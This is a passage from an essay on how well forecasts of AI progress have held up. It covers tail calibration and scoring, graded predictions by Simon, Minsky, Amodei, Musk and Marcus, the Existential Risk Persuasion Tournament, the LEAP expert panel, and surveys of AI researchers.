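One way around the shortage is to judge people on common events and assume their skill carries over to rare ones. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail, because a forecast can be calibrated overall and still unreliable about extremes. Proper scores don't solve the problem, because the most extreme outcomes hardly ever occur, so a forecast that is wrong only about them can score almost as well as one that gives the true probabilities.

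Allen and colleagues therefore propose two checks, which they apply at increasingly high thresholds. The first compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold with how often they were forecast to. The second checks whether the sizes of outcomes above the threshold were forecast correctly. A volcanologist who predicted the right number of eruptions but expected them all to be small could pass the first check and fail the second.

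In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared how often high temperatures occurred with how often forecasts made three days ahead implied they would. Temperatures in the top tenth for the place and season occurred 1.14 times as often as a leading set of physics-based forecasts implied. Record temperatures occurred 1.48 times as often, so the error was much larger on the most dangerous days. For the AI model WeatherNext2, the ratio for records was about 0.97. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts overestimated the chance of records, with a ratio of 0.72.

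Training a model with a score that emphasises extremes doesn't guarantee that it will pass the checks either, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025). The paper suggests adding a penalty for errors in the tail.

Wessel and colleagues could measure all this from one year of weather because there are new temperatures every day all over the world. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of transformative technologies, which appear too rarely.

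### Forecasting something that happens once

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year and a sceptic gives it 0.3%, close to Davidson's central estimate. Each year without AGI is 0.997 / 0.95, or 1.05, times as probable on the sceptic's view. After ten such years, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is only 1.6. The 5% forecaster's record is hardly worse than the sceptic's, though many people would probably be laughing at her by then. If AGI arrived in the eleventh year, that year alone would favour her by a factor of 17, and the whole record would favour her by a factor of about 10.

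A likelihood ratio of 10 is worth taking seriously, but it is no stronger than any other evidence with the same ratio, and it could be due to luck. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If AGI arrives by 2030, that will refute a forecast of 0%, but someone who gave it a 10% chance may still have been right about the odds.

The timing of the score can also distort what people say. A question such as "Will AGI arrive before 2030?" can resolve as Yes on any day before 2030, but as No only when 2030 comes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards can do best on such questions by overstating the chance of the event, even under a proper scoring rule. Among events that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date, such as elections, happened, compared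 with 17.1% of those that could come early. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own predictions of the two kinds and adjusted for topic, though they can't fully rule out some other bias about events that could come early. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be larger over longer periods. The simplest remedy they suggest is to ask about a fixed date and give out no rewards until then.

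Forecasters can also be scored on smaller questions along the way, such as how long a task AI systems will complete by the end of the year. This produces results much sooner, but the answers tend to all depend on how fast AI is improving. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates the problem with a series of coin flips. A hidden event decides in advance, with equal probability, whether every flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. A calibrated forecaster says 1/2 for each flip and has an expected log penalty of 0.69 per flip. Two other forecasters gamble, one by always saying 2/3 and the other by always saying 1/3. The one who guessed correctly has an expected penalty of 0.64 per flip, and the other has 0.87. The calibrated forecaster does best on average, but in a long contest she will almost certainly lose to whichever gambler guessed correctly. Similarly,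 the winner of a tournament with a hundred questions about AI may have made only one good guess, about the pace of progress.

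## The record of public predictions about AI

Questions in forecasting tournaments have deadlines and rules for settling them, and forecasters answer with probabilities. Most public predictions about AI are remarks in interviews, essays and social-media posts, so someone has to turn them into forecasts before scoring them. This works only if a prediction gives a date, is specific enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it came true, and was recorded word for word at the time. Whoever collects the predictions must also choose them without regard to how they turned out.

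Some collectors choose predictions because they failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, labels each entry either "open" or "closed (falsified)". It has no label for a prediction that came true, so it would contain no successes even if AI forecasters were right 95% of the time. It also lists as falsified a 2016 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, although he was describing a goal rather than making a forecast. He said that beating people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition was "one of our goals for the next five to ten years".

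AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes as well as failures. In September 2026 it covered 11 forecasts and had settled five, with one hit and four misses. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That is a 20% success rate, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to 72%. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Four of the five settled forecasts were about 2025, and forecasts with later deadlines, including three the site considers on track, don't count yet.

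A larger collection, Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, grades 12 predictions about 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own 2023 guess that models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle, underestimated it. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive by then. Forecasts of AGI in 2050 can't be graded yet, so they aren't in the tally.

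### Simon and Minsky

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original and found that Simon expected machines to be technologically able to do everything, but people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. The technological prediction failed badly, while the economic one was about right. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the remark to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, but the technological prediction failed by either date.

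Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which also proved wrong. His most quoted prediction, of a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and he may never have made it. Minsky vehemently denied it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The archive nevertheless lists the quotation among Minsky's failed predictions.

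Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group has turned out to be right, unless you think AGI had arrived by 2022. The 1960s predictions that people cite as proof that the field always overpromises came mostly from a few of its leaders.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

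Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace such anecdotes with counts. Two researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

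The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper is that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 predictions put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the theory.

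Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding rests on this error.

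Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people actually did, and this time the groups differed, though the samples were small. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. Half of that last group put it more than 75 years away. This doesn't show which group is right. AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or people who expect it soon might be more likely to choose the field.

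AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set. If the timelines are similar, later predictions probably differ from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

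AI Impacts, a research group, also compared predictions made before and after 2000, and the two groups looked similar. That is some evidence that forecasters weren't responding to new information. But the six predictions made before 1980 all put AI fewer years away than the overall median of 30.

The dataset is an unrepresentative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one version came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes cutting the 95 predictions to 65, partly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person. It also reports that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests a further bias of around two decades in predictions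 from groups selected for optimism, such as AI researchers, since optimists are more likely to enter the field.

Armstrong and Sotala also point out that predictions fifty years apart were common, so most of them must be wrong by a long way, whoever made them. This point doesn't depend on the spreadsheet column. But few people mention that the median date in the original dataset was 2030, so at least half of the predictions in the best-known study of AI forecasting failures are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

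### Amodei, Musk, Hinton and Aschenbrenner

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may be" writing nearly all of it in twelve. Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction as covering all the code anyone produces, but Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant or how to count it.

The six months ended in September 2025. In an interview soon afterwards, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, though the share might have been close to 90% if one also counted scripts run once and thrown away. Claude, Anthropic's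 chatbot, gave the prediction an F when a columnist at The Information asked it for a grade.

In January 2026 Fortune (2026) judged the claim largely true of Anthropic, but put AI's share at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. The article also gave Amodei's deadline as six to nine months, three months longer than he had actually given, so a record of predictions should quote the original words. A blogger at Daring Fireball had saved the prediction to laugh at it a year later, but by then he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all lines of code (*Claim Chowder*, 2026). In October, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing reported that AI's share of the company's own code was 90% in September 2026.

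If Amodei meant Anthropic, his prediction came true between a few months and a year late. If he meant everyone, he was wrong about 2025, and the estimates for 2026 disagree too much to show whether or when the prediction came true. Nobody can score the twelve-month claim, because "may be" is consistent with every outcome.

Redwood Research tried to work out how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance by six. On that reading, someone who doubted the claim would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei (one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2). His later statement that the prediction had come true worried Redwood Research more than the miss did.

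Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor grades this as mostly false, because AI systems in 2025 were far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and the Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". The second prediction is easier to grade because it allows no exceptions. With only weeks of 2026 left, there are still many things that some people do better than any AI system, such as organising a large wedding.

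Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. That is a good reason to reject his advice, but weaker evidence about his forecast, which concerned how well machines would read scans. To grade the forecast, one would compare deep learning systems with radiologists on the same scans in 2021.

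In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AGI would arrive, meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. 2027 isn't over yet, and a forecaster could defend "strikingly plausible" even if the year ended without AGI. His more concrete predictions have a mixed record. Spending on AI has grown even faster than he expected. But he also predicted that openly released models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead, and by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind and much cheaper. This matters for his policy advice, which relied on keeping the best models secret.

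### Sceptics and the mathematics results

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known sceptic about large language models. In July 2024 he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", though not disappear completely. He gave no date, but two years is a generous reading of "soon", and by then the prediction had failed on any meaningful reading. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

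Marcus also argued in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, that large language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns", as the subtitle puts it. This claim is harder to grade because returns on one method, such as training larger models on more text, could diminish while companies find other ways to improve their systems. As a forecast that overall progress would level off, it has done badly. In the spring of 2026 alone, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% success roughly doubled.

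His predictions with specific dates have done better. In 2025 he forecast that, by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It was the only prediction Taylor graded as simply correct. Sceptics have an advantage with short deadlines, since "not this year" is usually right. They deserve most credit when other people were betting heavily on the opposite, as many were about 2025.

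Cautious forecasts have failed most clearly in mathematics, where even OpenAI, which sells the technology, was too pessimistic by more than a year. In 2025 it said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In September an unreleased OpenAI model, coordinating as many as 10,000 smaller agents, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune (2026) also covered a bitter dispute about how the model reached the solution.

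A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem nobody could predict a solution date for, and took its age as a hint that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest who asked how much longer an AI would need to prove it and suggested several more years. Aaronson told the guest not to be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to the news that Alpöge had proved it with Anthropic's models.

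Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but not a sign of AGI, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. That is a fair point about what the proof shows, but Marcus made it after the event, so it is not evidence that he forecasts well.

In a year like this, a forecast's score can depend heavily on its deadline. In 2024 a commentator, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one in time, so his log penalty is 0.92, compared with 0.05 for a sceptic who said 5%. OpenAI's solution to one of the seven, Navier–Stokes, came about eight months after his deadline. If the question had been whether any AI model would solve one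 by the end of 2026, the same probabilities would have given McLau a penalty of 0.51 and the sceptic 3.0.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Single predictions are easy to cherry-pick, so it is better to grade everything a forecaster wrote down on one occasion. Three large sets of AI forecasts allow this, and the forecasters graded all three themselves.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI systems automating their own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75% after more data came in. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

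These percentages measure the speed of progress relative to the scenario, not the share of predictions that came true. The scenario puts its takeoff between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, takeoff would fall between roughly August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo think it would come somewhat later than these dates, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

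Results for individual predictions differed widely from the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider less informative.

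The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By its own count, the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes. The wording never changes after publication, and each verdict comes with a reason, so readers can check the grading.

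A 48% hit rate doesn't show whether these are good forecasters, because they gave no probabilities. That rate would be impressive if the typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but terrible if it had an 80% chance. They say most of their predictions were of unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing, and that they could have scored better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. By their own analysis, when they missed, they were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

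In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she scored all ten on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
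|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
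| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August, it had completed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. That fits her probabilities well so far, though she may turn out to have been slightly too cautious. She thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

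Her ambiguous case shows how much self-grading depends on the grader's judgment. Cotra first declared the 20% task done because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August. Several people then replied that the agents couldn't have explained their results well enough to write the paper. She still considers the prediction beaten "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She was arguing that her own forecast had been wrong, unlike an executive defending his company's forecast. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI.

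### Capabilities, jobs and growth

Predictions about what AI can do have often been too early, though recently by only months or a few years, and many predictions about mathematics were too late. Predictions about jobs have been much less accurate. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla said that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade, but there were more doctors in 2022 than in 2012. In 2025 an enthusiastic poster on Taylor's list predicted that Manus, a Chinese AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which the Forecast Ledger grades as a miss.

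The late-2026 figures show no upheaval on that scale. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, an unremarkable rate of growth. These figures rule out claims that AI would replace half of office workers by now. They don't show that nobody has lost a job to AI, because national averages can hide losses in particular occupations.

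Some economic predictions were too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey about 2025 in which forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two. But revenue measures what customers spend, and a company can spend heavily on AI long before it produces more or employs fewer people. Amodei's prediction about code is a small example of the gap between using AI and producing more. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

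Most claims about economic growth are too recent to grade. The forecaster Matthew Barnett said in 2025 that he didn't expect American growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, or labour-force participation to fall by more than half. He also expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. Both halves of his forecast are holding up so far, but three years remain, and most people who predict explosive growth expect it near the end of that period or later.

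## Experts, superforecasters and crowds on the same questions

People who make public predictions choose what to predict, so a comparison of Amodei's record with Marcus's partly reflects which questions each chose. Researchers avoid this problem by asking several groups the same questions at the same time.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risk of human extinction, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some would have answers within two years, while others were about the year 2100. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the forecasts in teams and wrote up the best arguments for high and low numbers. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and accurate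 predictions of what the other participants would forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two conflicting breakdowns of the 169 participants. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, writing with the institute about the biological questions, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's breakdown is almost certainly right, because Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament.

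The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

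The two groups disagreed widely about the long run, most of all about AI. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four of these were about what AI could do: its scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and whether it could earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

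| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the experts' probability for all four together would have been about 65 times the superforecasters'.

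### Equal accuracy overall

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than a forecast of no change or a simple program that extended the current trend.

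The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but only matched them overall, because they were less accurate on other topics. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

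Averaging over many questions also hides large errors on a few of them. If the institute had used Brier scores throughout, the probabilities in the table would give the superforecasters an average penalty of 0.82 on the four AI results and the experts 0.58. To make up for this, the superforecasters would have needed an advantage of only about 0.03 on each of the other 34 questions. A forecaster gains that much by saying 0% instead of 17% about something that doesn't happen.

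The no-change forecast did well for a similar reason. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always forecasts no change is like the futurist who says "it will change nothing", and would also have predicted that AI's score on MATH would stay at its 2022 level. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat the trend.

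Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This makes sense if people who disagree about 2100 mostly agree about the next two years. According to the full report, the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. When people make the same short-run forecasts, the results can't settle their disagreement about 2100.

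*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's main paper, likewise found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them soon, which would also explain why four months of argument changed so few minds. A reader of the announcement proposed another explanation, that experts willing to spend months on such a tournament are unusually open to strange ideas. As far as the published results show, nobody has tested this.

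The gap was even larger in a later study, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks still give those who estimated a low risk because they expected slow progress a reason to raise their estimates, but not those who expected fast progress and harmless systems. Another test comes in 2030, when the institute will settle a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

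### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants couldn't react to what followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is meant to track such reactions by surveying the same people repeatedly over three years. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer the questions.

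The panel uses the demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. In spring 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

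Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. They also expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. So superforecasters, who were more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, now expect slightly faster progress. The two studies surveyed different experts, though, and the panel includes many economists and policy specialists.

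The panel also rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, experts gave on average a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together make a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters put that combined chance at 31.5%.

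These figures are hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some panelists may expect AI to transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. The figures also summarise the panel differently, since a minority with very high estimates can raise an average but not a median. Someone looking for expert views on the next fifteen years would get a noticeably different answer from each question.

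Among people who answered both times, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore halved in nine months, narrowing more than it did during the tournament's four months of argument. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one, and 11% fell by more than one.

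A median also gives little indication of how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some questions also ask panelists to predict the panel's own later verdict. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after a critic found an error in how it had framed one of these questions.

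Early results suggest the panel has been too cautious about capabilities. In spring 2026, all three groups' median forecasts put the longest time horizon at the end of the year between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR added a model in that range before the survey closed.

The panel did worse on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His 2026 forecast was higher than most panelists expected. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

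On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above the average forecast, but the best score had already reached 53% a year before that date. Some panelists were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems, though only by 2030.

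### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys of AI researchers go back further than either of the institute's projects, so more of their forecasts can now be checked. In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at the game Angry Birds and writing a high-school essay. About six years later, Scott Alexander's Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened. He concluded that, taken together, the forecasts were "just right".

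A later scoring of the survey gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so their forecasts were only slightly informative. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. At that point, there was no sign that AI researchers generally expected progress to be slower or faster than it was.

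AI researchers surveyed in 2023 made forecasts about mathematics that have since turned out far too slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the survey, in which 2,778 respondents gave most of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years), proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years).

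The 2023 forecast of 27 years pointed to 2050. In December 2024 another survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. The two samples differed, so the four-year shift may mean little, but the later forecast was less accurate. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved within a few months.

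A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought an earlier solution was possible. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year, with a median 30 years away, would have given about a 4.5% chance of a solution within two years. Many researchers probably gave less, if they expected AI to need decades of improvement first. Either way, the results of 2026 were a large surprise, and they are good evidence against the researchers' reasons for expecting a long wait.

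Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. Journals can take years to publish a long proof, so a forecaster could have foreseen everything that happened in 2026 and still reasonably have predicted a date some years later.

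### Benchmarks and everything else

The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021, and another for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters also underestimated progress both times, and experts were even further off. Experts did better than skilled forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament, but Steinhardt's contests suggest that this advantage doesn't hold in general, even on benchmarks.

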